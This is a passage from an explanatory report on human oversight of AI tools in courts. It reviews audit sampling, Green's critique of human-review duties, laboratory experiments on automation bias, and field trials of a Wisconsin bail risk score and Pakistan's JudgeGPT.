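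An audit that finds no errors in its sample can also miss a serious problem in a small group. If only 15 of the 300 outputs concern young women, the audit cannot rule out an error rate of up to 18 percent for them, so the auditor would have to sample that group separately. Auditors also miss errors. If this auditor would catch only half of them, the upper limit on the whole tool's error rate is about 2 percent rather than 1.

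The result holds for the tool and the caseload that the auditor sampled. A software update, a new statute or a wave of unfamiliar claims can make it obsolete, so audits should take place after such changes as well as at regular intervals. Between full audits, smaller checks can give early warning. If the error rate rises to 5 percent, a random sample of 60 outputs has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one error.

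Reviewing a sample of decisions is enough only when individual errors do little harm. If a tool gets 1 percent of 10,000 decisions wrong, 100 people are affected, and almost none of their cases will be in the sample. A court can accept this for filing forms but not for detention, where a person has to review each case even if the tool is excellent on average.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

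Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws and guidance documents. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. Governments often use algorithms because they predict better than people do, but the policies then require people to judge the quality of those predictions, which is harder than making them.

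Green's more damaging point is that a duty to review falsely reassures policymakers that a flawed tool is safe to use, and shifts the blame to the person reviewing its output. When Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

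*Loomis*, the Wisconsin ruling on risk scores, is Green's main judicial example. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the COMPAS score. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so if it is not allowed to change any, there is no reason to show it to the judge. Like the EDPS, Green thinks an agency that expects to overrule its tool often should repair or drop it. Even perfect reviewers would not help where the tool's purpose is unjust, and they would make it harder to argue against using the tool at all.

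In place of blanket review duties, Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. An agency first has to justify the tool in writing. Some uses are off limits. For the rest, the role of the tool depends on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy tool** | People decide; the tool helps only as far as research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
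| **Trustworthy tool** | The tool decides, mostly or entirely | People decide; the tool helps only as far as research shows a benefit |

If the plan involves human review, the agency must show by experiment that the review works, ideally testing it first with laypeople and then with the professionals who will use the tool. The agency must also plan to monitor those professionals afterwards. In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the report before the agency can use the tool. Green's local model is a Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordinance that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

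Much of this is compatible with scaled supervision. Green uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgment on a single output, so the proposal is a demanding form of system-level supervision that allows case-level review where it has been shown to work. The evidence also applies to some court tools better than others, because much of it concerns predictions, which are far harder to check than a cited precedent. Green does mention one favourable result, in which staff using a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. Whether overrides usually help in deployed systems should be measured separately for each tool.

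The approval stage would be harder to transfer to courts. Unlike a council that can veto surveillance cameras, a legislature that approves judges' working tools one by one could put pressure on judicial independence. Publishing the evidence and inviting comments, which Green suggests for state and federal agencies, seems a better fit. There still seems to be no good reason to exempt courts from the demand for evidence before adoption.

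### Low risk because somebody checks

Scaling oversight to risk becomes circular when the risk class already depends on human review. BR4 in Brazil's annex classes a drafting tool as low-risk only if a judge supervises it. Tools in that class are exempt from compulsory audits on the assumption that the supervision works, but those audits could test that assumption. Article 6(3) of the AI Act has a milder version of the problem, because its exemption for tools that detect patterns in past decisions relies partly on "proper human review".

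The error can be large. Suppose a drafting tool proposes the wrong outcome in 10 percent of cases. If judges in one court catch nine in ten of these wrong proposals, 1 percent of rulings end up wrong, and "low risk" may be a fair label. If judges in another court catch two in ten, 8 percent of rulings end up wrong, but both courts would make the same entry in the register.

Defenders of such rules can argue that safeguards reduce risk and that any sensible risk assessment counts them. A tool that runs only after the judge has decided the outcome is indeed less dangerous than one that proposes it. But regulators can verify that limit from the tool's design, which they can't do for a judge's vigilance. They could avoid the circularity by classifying each tool according to what would happen if people accepted its output unchecked. A court could then qualify for lighter duties by showing that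 its judges catch a high share of the tool's errors, and lose them if it stopped measuring or the share fell. The Commission's draft guidelines already take this approach in part.

### Whether judging can be delegated at all

Some objections do not depend on error rates. The law gives the power to judge to particular people, who are answerable for how they use it. Someone who stands to lose a home or a child is entitled to have one of these people listen, weigh the reasons and take responsibility for the answer. On this view, weighing the reasons is itself the exercise of judicial power, so a machine that always reached the right outcome would still not have judged anyone. A person suing over $200 would also have the same right to a judge as a person suing over $2 million. Scaling supervision to risk would then be wrong in principle, because it treats supervision as a way to control quality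 when the issue is who has the authority to judge.

Quebec's chief judges take a similar position, describing judging as a human act. Green gives related reasons for keeping people in charge of decisions that need discretion. Algorithms follow rules fixed in advance, but some cases require balancing conflicting aims in unforeseen circumstances.

The argument strongly supports limiting who decides, but it offers less guidance on the work before the decision. Judges have long relied on clerks to research the law and prepare drafts, and few people think those judges have given up their office. Anyone who objects to AI drafts but not to clerks' drafts needs a further reason, such as a judge's ability to question a clerk about what the draft leaves out. The argument also doesn't rule out transcription or settle how closely to check a transcript, and risk is still a sensible guide to how much checking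 is needed.

A ban on delegation also needs evidence to work in practice, because judges can delegate the decision simply by signing every draft. To apply Colombia's test of whether the judge decided first, courts could set the software to prompt the judge for a provisional outcome before it shows the draft. Green lists this kind of prompt, a "cognitive forcing function", among the more promising ways to improve how people work with algorithms.

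The view is least convincing where litigants would rather have a fast answer than wait for a judge. Somebody with a small claim might prefer a machine's ruling today, with a right to a human judge on request, to a hearing in two years. Defenders could rightly reply that the state should provide enough judges, but that doesn't help people who are waiting now.

### If the machine follows the law more closely than the judge

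The opposite objection is that human correction could make rulings worse. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. That experiment varied whether the precedent favoured upholding the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which was supposed to be legally irrelevant. When the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while about 40 percent of the judges did. The model behaved more like the law students who had taken the same test. It still did not respond to sympathy when told that real judges do.

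Because the war crimes case was unusual, Posner and Saran (2026) turned to an ordinary car accident in *Silicon Formalism*. The plaintiff's non-economic damages came to $750,000, and the judge had to decide whether to apply Kansas law, which capped them at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which had no cap. GPT-5 made the legally correct choice in all 200 runs, while the 61 federal judges who had taken the original test did so 52 percent of the time. Sympathy did not explain the judges' choices, but a dislike of the cap might, since they applied it in 31 percent of cases when the law called for it in 46 percent.

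In the error model, a reviewer of a tool with *e* = 0 has no errors to catch, so every override adds one. *Judge AI* reports an older study of bail in New York with similar implications, in which Kleinberg and colleagues found in 2018 that following a machine-learning model could cut jailing by 41.9 percent without any increase in crime. If results like these carried over to daily court work, compulsory human review would protect the judge's role but harm defendants.

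Neither of Posner and Saran's experiments, however, tested how judges review an AI's answer. The judges decided alone, and they might have agreed with a good AI answer if they had seen one. They also had 50 minutes for the accident case and no clerks. The file contained settled facts and both sides' arguments, so the model did not have to decide which witness to believe.

Some of the judges' apparent errors may also have been legitimate uses of discretion. Half of the judges received a version set in Wyoming, where a firm rule applies the law of the place of the accident. The others applied South Dakota's looser standard, which uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Averaged over the four versions for each state, judges gave the expected answer about 77 percent of the time under the rule and 45 percent under the standard. Posner and Saran themselves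 doubt that the standard allows only one answer. If some of the other answers were legitimate, the gap between the judges and GPT-5 is smaller than it looks, but it does not disappear, since the judges also broke the firm rule fairly often.

The results for other models are a reason to supervise the system even if judges add little in individual cases. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, but GPT-4.1 followed the law only half the time. It got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, apparently because it favored the law of the state where both parties lived. Human judges who misread a rule usually do so in different ways, and other judges can correct them. A court system that relied on GPT-4.1 would have repeated its mistake in every such case, but a short test before adoption would have exposed the problem.

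Posner and Saran suggest that AI could decide some low-stakes disputes in which the rules apply mechanically, subject to review by human judges, who would keep ultimate control. One reason to keep judges in control is that they sometimes depart from a rule because following it would be unjust, and this flexibility may help the public to accept the law. Auditors of such a scheme would have to decide in advance how to score those departures. If they counted each one as a false override, they would penalise judges for flexibility that helps justify their role.

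## Laboratory experiments on catching machine errors

In a laboratory experiment, researchers decide which machine outputs are wrong, so they can calculate the share of errors that people catch. They also assign people at random to different versions of a task, so they can tell what changes that share. Courts usually cannot measure either of these. In most of the available experiments, people review a score, a grade or a recommendation. Very few involve legal drafts, and several predate the AI systems that courts now use.

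### Rejecting wrong advice without correcting it

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 150 laypeople in Spain judged three short criminal cases. In each case, seven witness statements all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. Participants could confirm the rating or change it to high, medium or low. Half saw the rating first, and the others gave their own verdict before seeing it.

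| Response to the wrong rating | AI rating first (76 people) | Own verdict first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it | 15 (20%) | 10 (14%) |
| Chose "medium" | 35 (46%) | 32 (43%) |
| Corrected it | 26 (34%) | 32 (43%) |

Five in six participants overrode the wrong rating, but only about two in five corrected it. The others who overrode it chose "medium", although the testimony supported the opposite rating. A judge who distrusts a "high risk" label might similarly impose moderate bail on someone who needed none. This would appear in an override log as an intervention, but the defendant would still be worse off than if the judge had used no tool.

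Of the 74 participants who gave their own verdict first, 49 were right before they saw the AI's rating and only 32 were right afterwards, so at least 17 abandoned a correct answer.

In a second experiment with 260 Spanish speakers, Agudo and colleagues removed the more ambiguous testimony and used nine cases, three of them with wrong ratings. Only 30 percent of participants corrected all three. About 23 percent followed a wrong rating at least once. The rest, nearly half, never followed one but chose "medium" at least once. Correct ratings helped people noticeably in the first experiment but made no significant difference in the second.

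### Working with a risk score

Risk scores are harder to review because nobody can know in advance whether a particular defendant will come back to court. In Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, 554 American laypeople each read profiles of 25 real defendants and predicted how likely each was to miss court or be arrested before trial. Some of them also saw a risk score, about as accurate as those that US courts use. The defendants had all been released, so the researchers knew what had happened and could pay participants more for better predictions. Each prediction earned

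reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested and 0 otherwise. Someone who predicted a 20 percent risk for a defendant who caused no trouble would earn 0.96.

| | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The score helped, but people gained only about 59 percent of the improvement that copying it would have given them. Overall, their changes to the score did more harm than good, and they had a poor sense of when to make them. More confident participants tended to do worse, and participants' ratings of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on their cases. They apparently never learned the outcomes, which left them little basis for these assessments, but judges often don't learn outcomes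 either.

Green and Chen also measured how far the score moved people's predictions:

influence = (*t* − *c*) / (*s* − *c*)

Here *c* is the average prediction for a defendant among people who didn't see the score, *t* is the average among people who did, and *s* is the score itself. An influence of 0 means people ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it. If people without the score predict a 30 percent risk on average, the score is 50 percent, and people with the score predict 42 percent on average, the influence is 0.6, close to the average in the experiment.

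When the score was higher than people's own estimate, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants, so people were more willing to raise their estimates for Black defendants. When the score was lower, race made almost no difference. The gap existed partly because people gave extra weight to prior convictions, which the score had already counted and which were more common among the Black defendants. An auditor who tested only the score would miss this bias, because it arises during the human review.

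Participants relied less on the tool in a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, as described by Agudo and colleagues. They predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, then saw a computer's prediction and could revise their own. Although they were told that the program was right 68 percent of the time, they changed their answers in only a minority of cases. This suggests little automation bias, but good review would also require them to reject wrong predictions more often than right ones.

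### When the reviewers are professionals

Most of these participants were laypeople recruited online, and trained professionals might do better. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, already marked as correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. This grade was always wrong, because the student had either four correct answers and deserved an 8, or one correct answer and deserved a 2. The researchers randomly attributed the suggested grade to a colleague or an AI system.

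When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were on average 1.38 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had suggested it, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. With controls for teachers' backgrounds, the AI label increased the distance from the fair grade by about 0.3 points, or 22 percent. When the suggested grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

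Teachers let harsh grades stand more when the grades were labelled as AI rather than human, but the larger problem is that much of the error remained under either label. Leaving the grade at 5 would have put it three points from the "fair" grade, and teachers removed only about half of that gap, even though a simple count would have revealed the error. Some of this may have been deliberate, since several teachers commented that they consider illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances when they grade, much as judges do when they sentence. The experiment also had no group that graded without a suggestion, so it cannot show how far teachers would have strayed from the "fair" grade on their own.

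The reason for the extra deference to harsh AI grades is less certain. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of it to teachers seeing the AI as competent. But they asked teachers about competence only after the grading, and the teachers rated human graders as more able than AI under both kinds of error.

Reviewers may also have to notice when a tool discriminates. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose which applicant to hire or lend to in 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had added up numbers against the clock or played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

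A third of the professionals worked alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The two groups with advice were equally likely to follow it, and neither followed it very often. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time.

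This apparent independence did not protect the applicants from bias. Professionals working alone slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. A tool can therefore bias results even when users often reject its recommendations, because small effects on each decision add up over many decisions. A court whose judges rejected nearly half of a tool's recommendations could still have this problem, though it would probably conclude that they were thinking for themselves.

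Professionals had a financial reason to follow the generic AI, since most would have earned more by obeying either system. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted better guidance on when to override. Judges should not have an employer's profits to consider, but they too may need to know whether an accurate recommendation can still be unacceptable.

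Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three Dutch experiments, one of them with civil servants, and found no general tendency to trust an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. Members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not, but they took part shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that had discriminated against families receiving childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually careful.

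Professionals can also fail to benefit from good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, while extra information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both draw on the same image. A judge who worries about a defendant's criminal record and then sees a high score based largely on that record could make the same mistake.

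In an experiment that Digital Health Insights reports, an AI classified patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment, and doctors accepted that the treatment worked even when just as many patients recovered without it. The doctors were no better at noticing this than laypeople in an earlier study.

### Deciding before seeing the output

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's is the best-supported way to improve review. In 2019, Green and Chen compared six versions of a prediction task in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. In one part, 1,156 laypeople predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested, and in another, 732 predicted whether borrowers would default. Some worked without a risk score. The others saw the score alone, found it already filled in as their answer, predicted before and after seeing it, received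 an explanation with it, or learned the real outcome after each case. Predicting first and revising afterwards gave the most accurate results for both defendants and borrowers.

Agudo and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which participants had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. Participants who answered before seeing an AI's wrong suggestion followed it less often and performed better than those who saw it first, though they still showed some automation bias.

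Agudo and colleagues' own results are less encouraging. People who decided before seeing the wrong rating gave better initial verdicts, but after seeing it, their final answers were not significantly better than those of the group that saw the rating first. In the second experiment the two groups did almost equally well, with 31 and 30 percent correcting all three errors.

These findings are compatible. Green and Chen's risk score was better than most of their participants, so people who moved towards it usually improved. Agudo and colleagues looked at cases where the advice was wrong, so moving towards it made judgments worse. Their software may have added to this effect, because in the last step participants had to confirm or modify the AI's rating and had no button to keep their own verdict.

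Colombia's test of whether the judge decided first is therefore useful but insufficient, because a judge can decide correctly and then switch to a wrong decision after seeing the AI's output. Agudo and colleagues suggest keeping the person's verdict as the decision, using AI as a second opinion, and giving disagreements to another person or a committee. A court could do this fairly easily if its software recorded the first verdict, though this would save much less time than having a tool draft the ruling. The record would also show how often judges changed their minds after seeing the output, which current logs do not show.

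### Explanations, warnings and feedback

The explanation in Green and Chen's comparison showed participants which facts had raised or lowered the score. Participants who saw the score, with or without the explanation, predicted better than those who saw no score. But none of the versions tested led people to rely on the score more when it was accurate and less when it was not.

In the Joint Research Centre experiment, the generic AI's screen showed how it graded every characteristic, so a professional could see a double plus for being male next to a double minus for being female. The researchers had also warned the professionals that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate. The professionals still followed it as often as they followed the fair AI. The warning may have had some effect, which can't be measured because every group that used the generic AI received it, but it did not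 prevent the discrimination.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told their participants that the tool's predictions were 68 percent accurate. They thought this figure probably made participants cautious, but it could not help them find the 32 percent of predictions that were wrong. The warning that *Loomis* requires for COMPAS scores has the same weakness.

Experience does not necessarily help either. Participants in Green and Chen's comparison who learned the outcome after each case predicted no better than people without a score. This may be because single outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of a tool that predicts probabilities. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people in their own experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

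Explanations look more promising when they let people check the answer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations, while explanations that pointed to relevant evidence could reduce this reliance. For example, a judge can check whether a claim is out of time more easily with a link to the page showing the date of the last payment than with a persuasive paragraph arguing that it is.

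### Training, time, accountability and planted errors

Court rules often call for training, enough time and clear responsibility, but the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of these measures. Worledge and colleagues gave all participants 80 minutes of training and the same time limit, so their study could not measure the effect of either. Feedback on past cases, a form of training, had no measurable benefit in Green and Chen's comparison. This result leaves open whether a course on a particular tool's typical errors would work better.

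Older research gives some support for holding people accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that students in a flight simulation made fewer automation errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or accuracy. Signing a ruling also makes a judge accountable, but in a vaguer way, since the judge may never learn that a draft contained an error. Paying people for accuracy is not enough by itself, since Green and Chen's participants were paid this way and still made the score's predictions worse.

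Several of these experiments used planted errors to measure vigilance, but none tested whether planted errors make people more vigilant. A court that copied the method in a training exercise should also include correct outputs, because staff who expect planted errors might start changing every output.

### Law students and real court files

The experiment closest to everyday court work concerns default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant does not respond to a claim. Research attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County have on average about four minutes to check a debt collection file against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that suggests whether each requirement is met and links its answer to quotes and tables in the file.

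They then asked 66 law students to review 12 real files each, with or without the assistant, in up to ten minutes per file. Other law students had already checked the files independently, three to a file, and the majority view on each requirement served as the correct answer.

With the assistant, average accuracy on a requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points and review time fell by about a quarter. The gains were largest where students had to search many pages for a fact. For instance, errors about the debt's balance when the original lender wrote it off fell by 62 percent.

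| Defect in the file | Number | Caught without AI | Caught with AI | Sound files passed without AI | Sound files passed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should block the judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% | 82% | 91% |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 61% | 94% | 93% | 91% |
| Needs corrected papers | 44 | 86% | 89% | 69% | 82% |

Students with the assistant caught more defects of all three kinds and, for two of the kinds, also passed more sound files. Improving on both measures is better than just becoming more suspicious or more trusting. However, the numbers of defects are small. The improvement from 73 to 82 percent in the top row comes from catching nine defects instead of eight.

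These percentages measure how well students found defects in the files, not how well they caught the assistant's mistakes. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but followed some in cases that students without AI would have got right. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone. On whether a debt buyer had proved the debtor's address, for example, accuracy was 85 percent for students alone, 89 percent for the assistant alone and 92 percent for the two together. On the seventh requirement, accuracy fell from 93 percent for the assistant alone to 91 percent with students. The gains over the assistant and this loss are all too small to be sure of.

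In Green and Chen's experiment, by contrast, people made the tool's predictions worse. One likely reason for the difference is that the students could check the answer, such as whether a file contained a signed declaration, and the assistant's links showed them where to look. Nobody can look up in advance whether a defendant will return to court. The study cannot show that the links caused the result, because it had no group that received recommendations without them.

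The experiment may understate the benefit for a busy court. The students without AI had a checklist and more than twice the court's usual time, and they rejected far more defective files than the court had. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects that should have blocked the judgment, and the court had rejected none of them on those grounds. But court attorneys have much more practice than the students, and it is unclear whether this would make them better or more complacent users of the assistant.

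### The missing experiments on draft rulings

A draft ruling is harder to review than a checklist because it may leave out a precedent or a fact. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), reviewers cannot find such omissions by checking the output, even in principle, and have to redo the research. The default judgment assistant largely avoids this problem because it works from a fixed list of questions, and a missing answer would be obvious.

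Experiments in which judges, clerks or law students look for known errors in AI-written rulings seem to be very rare. Worledge and colleagues mention three earlier experiments on lawyers or law students working with AI. In one, 59 law students completed drafting assignments much faster with GPT-4, with little or no change in quality. In another, 206 law students read legal complaints with AI help. Highlighted passages cut their time by 30 percent without a measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time and did not improve the work. In the third, only four lawyers took part, and they checked compliance with dataset licences. None, as Worledge and colleagues describe them, measured how many errors people catch in a draft ruling.

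A simple experiment could test whether judges catch errors in machine-written drafts. Researchers could take sound drafts and add an invented precedent to some, misstate a holding in others, and remove the losing party's best argument from the summary in others. They would need to leave some drafts unaltered to measure how often judges wrongly override sound ones. They could also vary whether judges write down a provisional outcome before opening the draft. Until researchers run such an experiment, courts that adopt drafting tools because they trust human review are relying on evidence about other tasks.

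### From the laboratory to the courtroom

These experiments have an advantage over court statistics because they assign participants at random. When two groups of teachers see the same wrong grade under different labels and respond differently, the label must be the cause, barring chance. It is much less clear how far the numbers apply in a courtroom.

The age of the technology affects how well some of these experiments apply today. Agudo and colleagues' fictitious AI was wrong in a third of cases, roughly as often as the risk tools it imitated. Many courts still use such tools, so the results are still relevant to them. The results are less relevant to current language models such as GPT-5, which made no errors in the car accident case that Posner and Saran gave it. People who review such a system will see far fewer errors, and the research on lost vigilance suggests that they will miss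 a larger share of those that remain. Error rates also depend on the task. GPT-4.1 failed half of Posner and Saran's cases, but in the default judgment assistant it was right on 87 to 98 percent of files, depending on the requirement.

Most of the experiments also reduce judging to a question with one right answer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that real judges have information that laboratory profiles leave out, such as signs of remorse, but also face distractions such as a defendant's manner. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (a 2021 study with lay participants) treats predicting rearrest and deciding whether to jail someone as separate tasks. Green and Chen (2020) explain in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that this distinction matters because a judge has to balance risk against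 other aims, including the defendant's liberty. A score that draws attention to risk could therefore improve predictions but make decisions worse.

The stakes in a laboratory are a few dollars or a donation to charity. A judge whose name is on a ruling might check more carefully than a participant who wants to finish. But a judge might also find it safer to follow the machine, as Kentucky's judges seem to have done once the legislature shared the blame. An experiment with small stakes cannot show which of these effects is stronger.

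Laboratory participants also work alone, and their answer is final. In court, the parties can object to an error and a higher court can reverse it, so some mistakes that a judge misses will still be corrected. This protection depends on somebody contesting the case. Worledge and colleagues report that only 6 percent of defendants in Los Angeles debt collection cases respond.

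## Field trials with working judges

In a field trial, researchers introduce a tool into a real court and randomly assign it to cases or judges. Unlike in a laboratory study, the judges have their usual workload and their rulings count. But the researchers don't plant errors in the tool's output, so they often cannot tell which outputs were wrong. Such trials are still rare. The two largest bodies of evidence come from trials of a risk score in Wisconsin and a chatbot in Pakistan.

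### A risk score in half of the hearings

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge or court commissioner holds a first hearing and usually chooses between a signature bond, which releases the defendant without payment, and cash bail, which requires a deposit before release. The county uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which draws on age and criminal history but not on race or gender. It rates the risks of missing court and of a new arrest on six-level scales, and flags some defendants for a risk of violent crime. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail.

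For two and a half years, the court saw the PSA in a randomly chosen half of eligible hearings. Commissioners did not have to follow it, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compares decisions by the judge alone, the judge with the tool, and the tool alone, using 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial. Its data are a slightly updated version of those Imai and colleagues analysed in 2023.

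### Outcomes that nobody sees

A judge can err by releasing someone on a signature bond who is then arrested again, or by setting cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. The court can count the first kind of error, but it never learns what a defendant with cash bail would have done without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's choice determines which outcomes anyone can see.

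Random assignment offers a way around it. Take an invented example with 1,000 hearings in each group:

| | Judge alone | Judge with tool |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 600 | 620 |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 150 | 155 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 225 |

Nobody knows how many of the 250 defendants with cash bail in the first group would have stayed out of trouble. But because chance created the groups, each should contain about the same number of such people overall. If the judge with the tool gave signature bonds to 20 more of them, 20 fewer must have received unnecessary cash bail. In general,

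change in unnecessary cash bail = −(change in signature bonds without a new arrest)

In the example, the tool adds five errors of the first kind and removes 20 of the second, for a net reduction of 15. The researchers can therefore tell whether the tool reduces errors without knowing how many the judge makes in total.

Assessing the tool alone is harder because it never decided a case, but Ben-Michael and colleagues know what it recommended in every case, even when the judge did not see the recommendation. Where the tool recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, the defendant's later conduct shows whether bail would have been unnecessary. Where the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge set bail, the outcome under a signature bond is unknown, so the researchers calculated a range from the best case for the tool to the worst. The range was narrow enough to be useful,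 partly because the tool was usually harsher than the judge when they disagreed.

### The judge did better than the tool

The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30 percent of cases. Showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so in most cases where the two agreed, the judge would have made the same choice without seeing it. A court without a comparison group could easily mistake that agreement for deference to the tool.

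The recommendations did not significantly change the judge's rate of either kind of error, overall or for any of the groups by race or sex. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the tool recommended cash bail and cases where it recommended a signature bond. Seeing the recommendation did not clearly help the judge decide when to depart from it in either set of cases.

The tool alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge did, with or without the tool's help. It would not have made significantly fewer errors of the other kind, releasing defendants who were then arrested again. Whether the tool is less accurate overall depends on how the two errors are weighted. With equal weights, its total error rate was significantly higher than the judge's only for non-white defendants. For defendants as a whole, the judge was clearly preferable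 if an unnecessary cash bail order counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, the results were inconclusive, but no weighting the researchers tried clearly favoured the tool.

Human review did better here than in Green and Chen's laboratory study, where people's changes made a risk score's predictions worse. One plausible reason is that a judge at a hearing knows things that the score and the laboratory profiles leave out. In Dane County, leaving the decision to the judge protected defendants from some of the tool's harshness. But the judge did about as well without the tool, so adopting it didn't measurably improve the court's accuracy.

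Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the court should show the tool only in certain cases. The best rule they found was to show it only when the defendant had the violence flag and fairly high scores on the other two scales. This would have lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing it. They also tested the language model Llama 3 as a replacement for the tool, and it too was harsher than the judge. Llama 3 is an old model, so that result is a poor guide to what a current one would do.

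The trial has important limits. Defendants given a signature bond may still be held, for instance at the request of immigration authorities, and some defendants given cash bail pay it and go free. The definition of a correct decision also depends only on what a defendant would do if given a signature bond, although a judge may have other reasons for the choice. A judge who sees the scores in half of the hearings might also learn to guess them in the other half, which would make the tool's effect look smaller. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests, partly to reduce the risk of one case influencing another.

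These figures also come from interim data covering about 40 percent of the enrolled cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarised the final report for the county in January 2024. Dane County had adopted the tool four years earlier, and began providing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody on 3 January 2020, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019).

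### A chatbot for Pakistan's trial judges

The Pakistani trial is much larger and concerns generative AI. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's Federal Judicial Academy to build JudgeGPT, which shares its name with Ferrari and colleagues' paper. The tool combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a search engine covering about 128,000 court opinions and 943 statutes. When a judge asks a question, the software finds the ten most relevant passages, adds them to the question and instructs the model to cite only the cases it has been given. Footnotes let the judge open the passages and check them.

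The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges from 118 districts, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, to three arms:

| Arm | Judges | JudgeGPT | Training | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access with targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use and check JudgeGPT | March 2024, September 2024 or February 2025 |
| Access with generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general | February 2025 |
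| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general | February 2025 |

The first arm is large because demand was high and the academy asked for more places in it. Both courses had six 90-minute evening lectures, homework and a final project. In the targeted course, judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and learned to check its answers against legal sources. The generic course covered subjects such as legal databases, machine learning and AI bias. Giving the control group a course as well was sensible because it separates the effect of the tool from the effect of attending lectures.

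In the follow-up survey, however, 55 percent of the control judges said they used generative AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The share was about 13 percentage points higher among judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training. The trial therefore mostly compares an official tool and a course with whatever judges were already using on their own, and it may understate AI's effect on judging.

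### More resolved cases, with some doubts

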